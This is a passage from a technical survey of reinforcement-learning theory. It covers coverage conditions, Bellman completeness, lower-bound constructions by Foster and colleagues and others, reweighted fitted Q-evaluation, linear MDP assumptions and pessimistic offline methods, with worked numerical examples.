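None of these definitions helps if the data rarely include a bad action and the function class can't infer its value from other data. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a slot machine with two arms, where most of the data come from the good one. If 999 pulls in 1,000 are of the good arm, the optimal policy's ratio to the data is about 1.001. But the policy that always pulls the bad arm is also admissible, so $C=1{,}000$. The sample bound is therefore a thousand times larger than if only the optimal policy mattered.

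The effect compounds over many steps. The same paper uses a combination lock with two arms and ten steps. Suppose, for illustration, that the data policy takes the correct action 90% of the time, and that ten wrong actions in a row lead to a state that no other sequence reaches. The optimal policy has a ratio of at most $0.9^{-10}\approx2.9$, while the policy that is always wrong has a ratio of $10^{10}$. Medical records have this structure because physicians seldom or never choose treatments with a poor prognosis. $C$ may then be infinite even if the records thoroughly cover the decisions of good physicians.

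The greedy policy can fail on such data, so the problem is not just a loose bound. Suppose the good arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the bad arm with probability 0.4, and the learner values an arm it has no data on at 0. With 100 pulls, the bad arm usually does not appear in the dataset, and the learner picks it about 4% of the time. With 1,000 pulls, the dataset contains about one pull of the bad arm. If that single pull gives a reward, the arm's estimated value is 1, and the failure rate rises to about 20%. With 100,000 pulls, failures almost disappear. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a two-step problem, where they ran each algorithm 100 times. The success rate of existing methods fell when rare transitions began to appear in the data, and recovered only once the dataset was very large. They changed the algorithm so that the data needs to cover only one good policy.

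### Without a discount factor

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the bound gives no guarantee when the goal is to maximize long-run average reward. Without discounting, $\mathcal T$ no longer shrinks the distance between functions, and in some processes the policies produced by plain value iteration never become optimal.

Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration*, restore convergence by shrinking each fit towards zero:

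$$f_k=\frac{k}{k+2}\,\widehat{\mathcal T}f_{k-1},\qquad f_0=0,$$

where $\widehat{\mathcal T}f_{k-1}$ is the usual regression on the relabelled data. They call this an anchor, and it amounts to a form of weight decay that fades as $k$ grows. Let $C$ be the largest ratio to $\mu$ of the distribution one step after any state and action, under any policy. After $K$ iterations, the loss in average reward is at most

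$$\sqrt C\Big(\frac{8}{K+2}\,\|Q^\star\|_\mu+\frac{2K}{3}\,\max_k e_k\Big),$$

where $e_k$ is the regression error in iteration $k$ and $Q^\star$ now solves the Bellman equation for average reward.

More iterations reduce the first term but increase the second, so for a loss of $\varepsilon$ the learner needs $K$ of order $1/\varepsilon$ and regression errors of order $\varepsilon^2$. The values can grow in proportion to $k$, which makes the squared regression error of order $K^2/n$. Setting $K^2/n=\varepsilon^4$ gives $n$ of order $1/\varepsilon^6$. If the learner also subtracts the midpoint of each fitted function's range, which doesn't affect the greedy policy, the values stay bounded and $n$ falls to order $1/\varepsilon^4$. For data from a single trajectory, the bound on the squared regression error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, and the two rates become $1/\varepsilon^{12}$ and $1/\varepsilon^8$.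 At $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring all other factors, the four rates range from $10^4$ to $10^{12}$, compared with 100 for the discounted rate $1/\varepsilon^2$. With independent data, the bounds also grow with $C^3$ instead of $C$.

These were the first such bounds for weakly communicating processes, in which some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Earlier results for average reward with function approximation assumed more about the process, such as linear transitions or every policy settling into a single long-run pattern, but their data had to cover only a good policy. Lee and Ryu need data that covers every policy, and their loss shrinks to zero only if the function classes are complete.

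## What the function class must contain

Bootstrapping requires completeness, which means that the function class must contain the update of every function the learner may use as a target, even though the goal is only to learn $Q^\star$.

### Larger classes can be worse

The class that contains only $Q^\star$ is complete, since $\mathcal TQ^\star=Q^\star$. To stay complete after adding a function $f$, the class must also contain $\mathcal Tf$, $\mathcal T^2f$ and so on. Each update multiplies the largest distance to $Q^\star$ by at most $\gamma$, so, as Chen and Jiang note, the sequence never repeats before it reaches $Q^\star$. One extra function can therefore require infinitely many others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out that a richer class can violate completeness more severely, even though enlarging the class is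 the usual response when it seems too small.

The earlier two-state process, which has no rewards, shows that enlarging a class can break completeness. The class containing only the zero function is complete, and fitted Q-iteration returns the right answer. Adding the functions with value $w$ at the first state and $2w$ at the second breaks completeness, and for $\gamma=0.9$ the iteration diverges. If we also add the constant functions and all sums of the two kinds, the class contains every function on the two states and is complete again.

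Even when the iteration doesn't diverge, its answer can be wrong. Each iteration multiplies $w$ by $\tfrac65\gamma$, so when $\gamma=\tfrac56$ every $w$ is a fixed point, and the learner returns its initial $w$ however much data it has.

In an episodic process the iteration stops after $H$ regressions, and realizability is enough if data are unlimited and coverage is full. The last regression recovers $Q_H^\star$ exactly, so the next regression's target is $Q_{H-1}^\star$, and so on back to the first step. With finite data, however, sampling error can grow from one regression to the next. Suppose every step has a copy of the two states, the rewards have mean zero, and noise leaves an error of $w$ in the last fit. Each earlier regression multiplies the error by 1.2, so with $H=30$ the error at the first step is about 198 times as large. Offsetting this growth takes about 39,000 times as much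 data.

Chen and Jiang prove that, for a given grouping of states, the class of all functions that are constant on each group is complete exactly when states in the same group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group. Realizability only requires states in the same group to have the same optimal values. Two states can have equal values even if their rewards and transition probabilities differ, and the main hardness result for fixed datasets relies on this.

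### The cost of a small misfit

If the class is only nearly complete, the inherent Bellman error adds a term to the bound for fitted Q-iteration that more data cannot reduce. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* has a similar term in its bound for a different problem, correcting a given value predictor. Its method estimates the predictor's errors, groups states by the estimate and corrects each group separately. When the error model is trained on one-step transitions, the bound on the remaining error includes the inherent Bellman error of the grouping multiplied by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, a factor of 90 for $\gamma=0.9$. This term remains even if the error model fits its training target perfectly.

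For an online learner the corresponding term grows in proportion to the number of episodes. When the transitions and rewards are only within $\zeta$ of linear, each label in LSVI-UCB has a bias of up to order $\zeta H$. Let $b_\tau$ be the bias of label $\tau$. After $k$ episodes, the biases shift the prediction at $\phi$ by

$$\Big|\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\sum_{\tau\le k}\phi_\tau b_\tau\Big|\;\le\;\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_\tau b_\tau^2}\;\lesssim\;\zeta H\sqrt k\,\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}} .$$

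Biases can all have the same sign, so they may not average out as independent noise does. To stay optimistic, the learner must widen its bonus by a factor that grows like $\sqrt k$. This growth cancels the decrease in $\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$, so the bonus never falls below a certain level.

Jin and colleagues widen the bonus by order $\zeta H\sqrt{dk}$, which adds regret of order $\zeta dHT$. By the inequality above, widening it by order $\zeta H\sqrt k$ is enough, which reduces the added regret to order $\zeta\sqrt d\,HT$. For $d=10$, $H=20$ and $\zeta=0.001$, the added regret is about 1.3 per episode instead of 4, ignoring constants and logarithms.

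The remaining $\sqrt d$ may be unavoidable. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, describe related results for a learner with a simulator, when linear functions approximate the values of all policies to within $\varepsilon$. Work by Yang and Wang and by Lattimore and colleagues shows that the learner can find a policy within order $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ of optimal from polynomially many samples, but Du and colleagues proved that getting within order $\varepsilon$ can take exponentially many.

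### Realizability and full coverage are not enough

Chen and Jiang conjectured that no algorithm can learn efficiently from a fixed dataset with only realizability and concentrability. They also showed that a proof would need an unusual example. Suppose the learner has a class $\mathcal M$ of transition models that contains the true one. It can let $\mathcal F$ be the optimal value functions of all these models, and let $\mathcal G$ contain the update of each of those functions under each model. Both realizability and completeness then hold automatically, and the minimax algorithm needs only

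$$n\approx\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}$$

transitions. A realizable model class is therefore enough, offline as well as for UCRL-VTR online. A hard example must have an enormous number of possible environments but very few possible value functions.

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, constructed one and proved the conjecture. From the start state, action 1 leads to a state that pays a known reward of $\tfrac38\gamma$ at every step. Action 2 leads to a random member of an unknown set $I$ of intermediate states. A state in $I$ leads either to X, which pays 1 forever, or to Y, which pays nothing. The intermediate states outside $I$ are unreachable from the start, and they lead to Y or to a state Z. There are two kinds of environment:

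| | First kind | Second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in $I$ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability of X from a state in $I$ | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability of Z from a state outside $I$ | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Best first action | 1 | 2 |

The learner only has to find out whether a state in $I$ leads to X with probability 1/4 or 1/2. An online learner could take action 2 a few dozen times and count how often X follows. The dataset, however, contains transitions from all intermediate states in equal proportion, and none from Z. In both kinds of environment, the next state after a random intermediate state is X with probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac18$, Z with probability 3/8, and Y with probability 1/2.

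To tell the two kinds apart, the learner must see some intermediate states more than once, and with $S$ states, repeats become common only after about $\sqrt S$ samples. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm with fewer than order $S^{1/3}$ samples loses a constant fraction of the highest possible return in some environment, even though concentrability is at most 16 and the value class has only two functions. The reward at Z makes all intermediate states equally valuable, so $Q^\star$ does not depend on which of them are in $I$.

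Completeness fails here. Let $f_1$ be the optimal value function of the first kind of environment, and suppose the true environment is of the second kind. In units of $1/(1-\gamma)$, $f_1$ is $\tfrac14\gamma$ at every intermediate state, but $\mathcal Tf_1$ is $\tfrac12\gamma$ on $I$ and $\tfrac16\gamma$ elsewhere. A second class that contained $\mathcal Tf_1$ for every possible $I$ would need a number of functions exponential in $S$. The average of $\mathcal Tf_1$ over the data is $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12\gamma+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac16\gamma=\tfrac14\gamma$, the value of $f_1$ at every intermediate state. If fitted Q-iteration starts at $f_1$, it therefore stays there and picks the wrong action even with unlimited data.

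Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage, since the data would be easy to use without the unreachable states. One might object that real data come from policies and contain no unreachable states. Their second theorem covers data from a mixture of policies, with a lower bound of order

$$\min\Big\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\;2^{C/32},\;2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\Big\}.$$

This bound is weak for moderate $C$, because $2^{C/32}$ is only 4 at $C=64$ and reaches a million at about $C=640$. The first theorem's bound is also modest for many finite problems. With 50 yes-or-no variables, $S^{1/3}$ is about 100,000, which is not a large dataset. The results rule out a guarantee independent of the number of states, but they do not show that typical problems of this size are hard.

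The construction depends on random transitions. If transitions are deterministic, the double-sampling variance disappears, and minimising the squared temporal-difference error succeeds with only realizability and concentrability.

### Linear optimal values without a fixed dataset

A learner that can collect its own data might seem to need less. Suppose $Q^\star$ is linear in $d$ known features, so that the learner only has to find $d$ weights. Weisz and colleagues prove that even with a simulator, which returns a sampled next state and reward for any state and action, finding a good action can take

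$$\min\big\{e^{\Omega(d)},\,\Omega(2^H)\big\}$$

queries. Their construction gives every state exponentially many actions, whose feature vectors are nearly orthogonal. The true weight vector equals the feature vector of one of these actions, so that action stands out and the others look almost the same. Only the last step has random rewards, and there the differences in value are exponentially small and disappear in the noise. Going backwards, the differences grow at each step, until at the first step a wrong choice is costly.

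Least-squares value iteration can solve such problems to within $\delta$ of optimal using on the order of $H^5d^{H+1}/\delta^2$ queries. We would expect the factor $d^H$ if each regression multiplied the error by $\sqrt d$, much as each one multiplied it by 1.2 in the two-state example.

Since the construction depends on tiny differences, one remedy that works with a simulator is to assume that the best action beats every suboptimal one by a constant margin in every state. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that this assumption is not enough without a simulator.

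Their example has one state and one action for each of $m$ nearly orthogonal unit vectors $v_1,\dots,v_m$, and one action $a^\star$ is the secret. In state $i$, taking an ordinary action $j\neq i$ leads to state $j$ with probability $p=\langle v_i,v_j\rangle+\tfrac13$ and otherwise ends the episode for practical purposes. Since the inner products are at most $\tfrac16$ in size, $p$ lies between $\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac12$. The reward is $-p/3$. The secret action ends the episode and pays $\langle v_i,v_{a^\star}\rangle+\tfrac13$, which is therefore the optimal value of state $i$. For an ordinary action,

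$$Q^\star(i,j)=-\frac p3+p\Big(\langle v_j,v_{a^\star}\rangle+\frac13\Big)=\big\langle p\,v_j,\;v_{a^\star}\big\rangle ,$$

which is linear in the known feature $p\,v_j$. The best action wins by at least $\tfrac1{24}$ in every state.

The rewards and transitions of ordinary actions contain no information about $a^\star$. The learner can find it only by trying it, which has probability $1/m$, or by reaching the last step, where the rewards depend on $v_{a^\star}$. The probability of reaching that step is at most $2^{-(H-1)}$, or one in 524,288 for $H=20$. With a simulator, the learner could go straight to the last step and find the weights from about $d$ queries.

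The constants again make the lower bounds weak for small problems. The construction has $m=e^{d/288}$ actions, so it needs about 4,000 features to have a million actions, and with ten features it has only one action. The lower bounds also require the number of actions to grow exponentially with $d$.

### Better coverage in place of completeness

A different way round the offline lower bound is to ask more of the data. In 2021 Xie and Jiang gave an algorithm that needs only realizability. Its coverage condition, as Foster and colleagues state it, is

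$$\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{\mu(s')}\le C\qquad\text{for all }s,a,s'.$$

This push-forward condition applies to every transition, including those from states that no policy reaches. The hard example violates it because states outside $I$ lead to Z, and the data contain no samples from Z. If they did, the reward there would immediately identify the environment.

The algorithm is a tournament between candidate value functions. To compare $f$ with $f'$, it groups state-action pairs to which both functions give nearly the same values. If either function is $Q^\star$, then $Q^\star$ is nearly constant on each group. The learner regresses onto functions that are constant on each group. This only averages the labels within a group, so it cannot amplify errors the way fitting $w$ and $2w$ does. With 100 value levels there are at most 10,000 groups, regardless of the number of states. A candidate wins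 if its error is small in every comparison with the others.

The condition is very strong for processes with little randomness. If a state and action lead to $s'$ with certainty, $\mu(s')$ must be at least $1/C$, so at most $C$ states can be reached this way. The condition suits processes whose transitions spread over many states.

The offline lower bound still applies when all policies' values are realizable, meaning that the class contains $Q^\pi$ for every policy $\pi$. The hard example already satisfies this assumption, since the choice of action there matters only at the start. The assumption is enough if the learner has a simulator that can restart from the data distribution, because the learner can replace bootstrapped targets with the returns of actual episodes.

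### Reweighting the regression

Three recent papers keep bootstrapped regression and change only the weights of the observations. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) estimates $Q^\pi$ for a given policy $\pi$. It attributes divergence to a mismatch between norms. Least squares projects onto the function class in the norm of the data distribution, but the Bellman update may increase distances in that norm.

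Their remedy is to weight the regression by the states and actions that $\pi$ itself visits. Start from the states in the data, follow $\pi$, and restart at each step with probability $1-\beta$. The resulting distribution $d_\beta$ satisfies $d_\beta=(1-\beta)\xi+\beta\,d_\beta P_\pi$, where $\xi$ is the restart distribution and $d_\beta P_\pi$ is the distribution one step later. So $d_\beta P_\pi$ is at most $d_\beta/\beta$ everywhere, and for any function $g$,

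$$\|P_\pi g\|_{d_\beta}^2\le\mathbb E_{d_\beta P_\pi}[g^2]\le\frac1\beta\|g\|_{d_\beta}^2 .$$

A Bellman update therefore multiplies distances by at most $\gamma/\sqrt\beta$, which is below 1 if $\beta>\gamma^2$. Projecting onto a closed convex class in the same norm does not increase distances.

In the two-state example with $\beta=\gamma=0.9$ and restarts equally likely at either state, the first state gets weight 0.05 and the second 0.95. Each regression then multiplies $w$ by about 0.91 instead of 1.08, so the iteration converges to the true value.

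If the class does not contain $Q^\pi$, the error of the limit is at most $1/(1-\gamma/\sqrt\beta)$ times the smallest error possible within the class, a factor of about 19.5 here. This is an ordinary approximation error, which a larger class can only reduce.

The learner doesn't know the weights, which are ratios of $d_\beta$ to the data distribution. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) estimates such ratios by a similar iteration, which fits the logarithm of the ratio and measures distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The ratio update shrinks this divergence by a factor of $\gamma$, and the projection is compatible with the divergence, so the method needs only a class that contains the true ratio. Together, the two methods need a class that contains $Q^\pi$ and another that contains the ratio, but neither has to be complete.

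This is consistent with the lower bound because, in the hard example, restarting at a state outside $I$ can lead to Z, which the data do not cover, so no finite ratio exists. In general, the assumption about values is weaker, but the learner needs prior knowledge about a second unknown function.

Finding an optimal policy is harder because the weights depend on the policy, which changes during learning. *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) replaces the maximum with a smooth version controlled by a temperature. Near the solution, the smooth update behaves like the evaluation of a single policy, and the reweighted iteration converges. The region where this holds shrinks as the temperature falls, so the algorithm starts at a high temperature, where it converges from any starting point, and lowers it gradually. To reach the ordinary optimum, it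 also needs a condition that limits how often the two best actions are nearly tied.

### Four linear assumptions

For linear functions of known features, the strongest of the four main assumptions is that the MDP is linear, and the weakest is that $Q^\star$ is realizable. Neither of the two in between implies the other.

| Assumption | What must be linear | Survives extra features | Online samples |
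|---|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | the update of every value function | yes | polynomial |
| Linear Bellman completeness | the update of every linear function | no | polynomial |
| All policies' values | $Q^\pi$ for every policy $\pi$ | yes | polynomial |
| Optimal values | $Q^\star$ only | yes | exponential in the worst case |

Linear Bellman completeness concerns the update with the maximum over actions. Jin and colleagues show that if completeness is required for every policy's update instead, the transitions themselves must be linear, provided that there are finitely many states and each has two actions with different features.

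Linear values for all policies and linear Bellman completeness are separate conditions, and neither implies the other. In a small example similar to one in *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026), two actions with the same feature lead to two different states. The states have different features but the same value under every policy, so all policies' values are linear. Completeness fails because a linear function can give the two states different values. Its Bellman update then gives the two actions different values, which no linear function can match because the actions share a feature. The linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, satisfies linear Bellman completeness with quadratic features, but a policy that is not linear in the state generally has values that are not quadratic.

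### Why exploration bonuses fail

Under linear Bellman completeness, GOLF needs only polynomially many samples, but its search is computationally intractable. LSVI-UCB avoids such a search by using bonuses, but these can break completeness.

Suppose action $a$ leads with equal probability to a state with feature $(1,0)$ or one with feature $(0,1)$, while action $b$ always leads to a state with feature $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. For every linear function with weights $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$, both actions have the expected next value $\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2)$, so they can share a feature without violating completeness. If the data matrix is $\Lambda=nI$, the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt n$ at both states that $a$ can reach but only about $0.71\,\beta/\sqrt n$ at the state after $b$. Adding the bonuses therefore gives the two actions different expected next values, and no function of their shared feature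 can represent both. The regression fits a value between the two and may underestimate $a$, so the learner's value estimates can stop being optimistic.

In a linear MDP this cannot happen, because actions with the same feature have the same distribution over next states.

### Efficient computation

It has been an open question for years whether an algorithm can learn under linear Bellman completeness with both samples and computing time polynomial in $d$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Golowich and Moitra gave such an algorithm in 2024 for problems with a constant number of actions. Its complexity is exponential in the number of actions, and it assumes that the weights of every Q-function are bounded, which completeness does not guarantee.

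*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) removes both restrictions when transitions are deterministic. Starting states and rewards can still be random, and the number of actions can be infinite if the learner can find the action with the highest linear score. An earlier algorithm for this setting, by Wu, Sekhari and colleagues, also had to maximise linear functions over the features of all states.

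The algorithm first explores one step of the episode at a time. At step $h$ it keeps the subspace spanned by the feature directions it has found so far. For each direction outside this subspace, it runs fitted Q-iteration with an artificial reward, the feature's component in that direction, to find a policy that makes this component as large as possible. If the policy often produces features outside the subspace, the algorithm adds a direction and keeps the policy. It can add at most $d$ directions per step.

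When transitions are deterministic and rewards are artificial, the labels in these regressions contain no noise, so least squares recovers the Bellman update exactly in every direction that the data span, and no error accumulates across steps. With enough data, few new samples fall outside this span, because among $n+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ can lie outside the span of the others. A new random sample therefore falls outside the span of $n$ earlier ones with probability at most $d/(n+1)$, which is 1% for $d=10$ and $n=999$.

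After exploration, the learner estimates the weights of the real rewards, which are bounded, and plans with the estimates as if they were exact. It never has to estimate a Q-function from noisy labels, so the size of the Q-function's weights doesn't matter.

Ke and colleagues obtain an efficient algorithm for the other middle assumption, again with deterministic transitions. After each episode, the algorithm finds the last step at which the data did not yet cover the chosen state-action pair, and stores that pair with the sum of the rewards that followed, rather than a bootstrapped estimate. After that step, the episode visited only states whose actions the data already cover, and the algorithm freezes its policy at such states, so the stored sum remains a valid sample of the current policy's return. If transitions were random, the same pair could later lead to a state where the policy is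 still changing, and the stored sum would become outdated.

The regret is of order $dH^3\sqrt K$. For $d=10$ and $H=20$, ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an average regret of 1 per episode takes 6.4 billion episodes. LSVI-UCB takes 160 million in a linear MDP.

When Mhammedi and colleagues wrote in July 2026, it was still unknown whether linear Bellman completeness allows computationally efficient learning with random transitions and many actions, and no later paper appears to have settled the question. When all policies' values are realizable, the known algorithms for random transitions without a simulator also learn from polynomially many samples, but they rely on either an intractable search or solving classification problems that can be NP-hard.

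## Learning when the data cover only a good policy

Fitted Q-iteration needs data that cover every policy, but real datasets rarely do. Single-policy coverage is a much weaker condition because it limits only the ratio between one good policy's state-action distribution and that of the data. In the earlier slot-machine example, this lowers the coefficient from 1,000 to about 1.001.

A greedy learner cannot benefit from the weaker condition, because it still compares the good policy with alternatives it knows little about. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) describes this failure in a one-step problem with normally distributed rewards. Suppose the best action has mean reward 0.5 and 10,000 trials in the data, while 100 other actions have mean 0 and one trial each, all with standard deviation 1. The largest of the 100 single rewards is about 2.5 on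 average, so the greedy learner almost always picks an action with mean 0. Each estimate is unbiased, but choosing the highest one favors actions whose rewards were overestimated. If the learner subtracts $4/\sqrt N$ from the estimate for an action with $N$ trials, the best action scores about 0.46, and the chance that any other action scores higher is about 0.04%.

In the 2020 paper with the slot-machine example, Liu and colleagues use a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. Their algorithm estimates how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. If the estimate is below a threshold, the algorithm sets the pair's value to 0, the lowest possible, both in the regression targets and in the final choice of action. The resulting policy competes with every policy that rarely visits the pairs below the threshold. But estimating a density over all states and actions adds an error term to the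 bound, and the user has to choose the threshold.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

The pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues subtracts a penalty in every regression. Let $\hat{\mathcal T}_hf_{h+1}$ be the regression estimate of $\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}$. Suppose the learner can compute a function $\Gamma_h$ such that, with high probability,

$$\big|(\hat{\mathcal T}_hf_{h+1}-\mathcal T_hf_{h+1})(s,a)\big|\le\Gamma_h(s,a)\qquad\text{for all }s,a,h.$$

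The learner starts from $f_{H+1}=0$, works backwards with $f_h=\hat{\mathcal T}_hf_{h+1}-\Gamma_h$, clipped between 0 and $H-h+1$, and outputs the greedy policy $\pi_f$. At every state and action, this gives

$$0\le\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}-f_h\le2\Gamma_h .$$

There are no overestimates, so the earlier decomposition leaves only the underestimates along the comparison policy $\pi$, which can be any policy:

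$$V_1^{\pi}(s_1)-V_1^{\pi_f}(s_1)\le2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

Uncertainty therefore reduces the guaranteed reward only in the states and actions that the comparison policy visits. The bound holds for all comparison policies at once, so the learner competes with the best-covered good policy without knowing which one it is.

In a linear MDP, the penalty is $\Gamma_h=\beta\|\phi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$, which is the bonus of LSVI-UCB with its sign reversed. The targets again depend on the data, so the same union bound over value functions makes $\beta$ of order $dH$. Let $\Sigma_h=\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[\phi\phi^\top]$ have rank $r$, and suppose that the $K$ recorded episodes cover the optimal policy in the sense that $\Lambda_h\succeq I+cK\Sigma_h$ for a constant $c$. Then

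$$\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}\|\phi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_h\Lambda_h^{-1})}\le\sqrt{\frac{r}{cK}},$$

and the loss is of order $dH^2\sqrt{r/K}$. Since $r\le d$, this is at most $\sqrt{d^3H^4/K}$. For $d=10$ and $H=20$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss falls to 1 after 160 million episodes, the same number that LSVI-UCB needs when it explores for itself. If the optimal policy visits features in only one direction at each step, 16 million are enough.

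Jin and colleagues prove that this method is optimal for linear MDPs up to factors of $d$ and $H$. They also allow the data to come from a policy that changed during collection, as long as each reward and next state depends on the past only through the current state and action.

### Pessimism about whole policies

Subtracting penalties can break completeness, just as adding exploration bonuses can. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid such penalties by keeping sets of plausible value functions, much as GOLF does, and being pessimistic only about the value of the starting state.

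They work in the discounted setting with a class $\Pi$ of candidate policies. Write $f(s,\pi)$ for the average of $f(s,a)$ over the actions that $\pi$ takes at $s$. Each policy has its own Bellman operator, which uses this average in place of the maximum:

$$\mathcal T^\pi f(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,f(s',\pi).$$ For each $\pi$, the learner labels the data with $r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$ and forms the version space $\mathcal F_\pi$. This set contains every $f\in\mathcal F$ whose squared error on its own labels is close to that of the best fit. The learner then outputs

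$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal F_\pi}f(s_1,\pi).$$

The guarantee assumes that $\mathcal F$ contains $Q^\pi$ and $\mathcal T^\pi f$ for every policy $\pi\in\Pi$ and every $f\in\mathcal F$. Then, with high probability, $Q^\pi$ is in $\mathcal F_\pi$ for all $\pi\in\Pi$. The proof has three steps.

1. The return of a comparison policy $\pi$ is at most $\max_{f\in\mathcal F_\pi}f(s_1,\pi)$, and the return of $\hat\pi$ is at least $\min_{f\in\mathcal F_{\hat\pi}}f(s_1,\hat\pi)$.
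2. By the choice of $\hat\pi$, the second quantity is at least $\min_{f\in\mathcal F_\pi}f(s_1,\pi)$. The loss is therefore at most the difference between the highest and the lowest plausible value of the same policy $\pi$.
3. Telescoping turns this difference into Bellman errors averaged over the states and actions that $\pi$ itself visits.

Let $C_\pi$ be the largest ratio, over $f\in\mathcal F$, of the mean squared error $(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2$ under $\pi$ to that under the data. It never exceeds the largest density ratio. The result is

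$$V^\pi(s_1)-V^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\lesssim\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, $C_\pi=20$, $\delta=0.01$, a million functions and a million policies, limiting the loss to 10% of the highest possible return takes about 6.4 million transitions, ignoring constants. The corresponding figure for fitted Q-iteration was 370 million. The saving comes from choosing functions whose own Bellman errors are small, as in the minimax algorithm of Chen and Jiang. Pessimism weakens the coverage condition, since $C_\pi$ concerns a single policy. If $\pi$ is the policy that collected the data, then $C_\pi=1$, so with enough data the learned policy is never much worse than $\pi$.

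For linear functions and a small number of actions, Xie and colleagues' method needs fewer samples than pessimistic value iteration by a factor of $d$. Their first proof, which used greedy policies, contained a mistake. The corrected proof uses softmax policies, whose action probabilities are proportional to exponentials of linear scores.

Searching over all policies is intractable. A practical variant alternates between finding a pessimistic value function for the current policy and shifting the policy towards actions to which this function assigns high values. In general, its loss shrinks only as $n^{-1/5}$, so halving the loss takes 32 times as much data.

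### A hidden partition

Q-learning methods approximate only $Q^\star$, so ideally realizability of $Q^\star$ and ordinary Bellman completeness would replace the assumption about all policies' values. These two assumptions are enough when the data cover every policy, but Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that they are not enough when the data cover only the optimal policy.

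Their example has three steps. At the start, actions $u$ and $v$ pay 1 with probabilities $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12+\Delta$, in an order the learner does not know. The better-paying action leads to a random state in a group $W_B$, and the other to a random state in a group $W_A$. The two groups are equally large, and which states belong to which group is hidden. A state in $W_A$ leads to state $s_A$ and a state in $W_B$ leads to $s_B$, with no choice and no reward. The last step has three actions:

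| | $z$ | one of $x$, $y$ | the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at $s_A$ | 0 | 1 | $-2$ |
| Reward at $s_B$ | 1 | 0 | $-2$ |

Rescaling puts the rewards back between 0 and 1. The data policy picks $u$ and $v$ equally often and always picks $z$ at the end. The optimal policy takes the first action with the higher reward and then $z$ at $s_B$. The ratio of its state-action probabilities to those in the data is at most 2.

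Both $s_A$ and $s_B$ have optimal value 1, so every middle state also has value 1. The class needs only four functions, one for each combination of the better first action and the safe choice between $x$ and $y$. This class is complete because either version of the last step gives the middle states the value 1, and the update at the start then adds 1 to the true mean rewards.

The data contain no trials of $x$ or $y$, so the learner cannot tell which of them incurs a loss of 2 and should always pick $z$. Action $z$ gives reward 1 at $s_B$ and 0 at $s_A$, so the learner must find out whether $u$ or $v$ leads to $W_B$. It can compare the rewards of $u$ and $v$, which takes about $1/\Delta^2$ samples, or look for a middle state that appears both as the outcome of a first action and as the start of a recorded second step. With $S$ states, such a repeat becomes likely only after about $\sqrt S$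 samples. The function class does not help because it gives all middle states the same value. Until one of these methods succeeds, the learner can only guess, with an expected loss of $\tfrac12+\tfrac\Delta2$.

To cover smaller target losses, the full construction enters this problem with probability $4\varepsilon$ and otherwise pays nothing. A loss of at most $\varepsilon$ then requires

$$n\ge\Omega\Big(\frac1\varepsilon\min\Big\{\sqrt S,\ \frac1{\Delta^2}\Big\}\Big)$$

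transitions. In most problems, confusing two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$ costs only $\Delta$. Here it costs about $\tfrac12$ even if $\Delta$ is tiny, because the better action also leads to the only part of the environment where the learner knows how to act. For 50 yes-or-no variables, $\sqrt S$ is about 34 million. The proof's constants are less impressive. With $\Delta=0.001$ they rule out a loss below $\tfrac14$ only for fewer than about 15,600 transitions per step.

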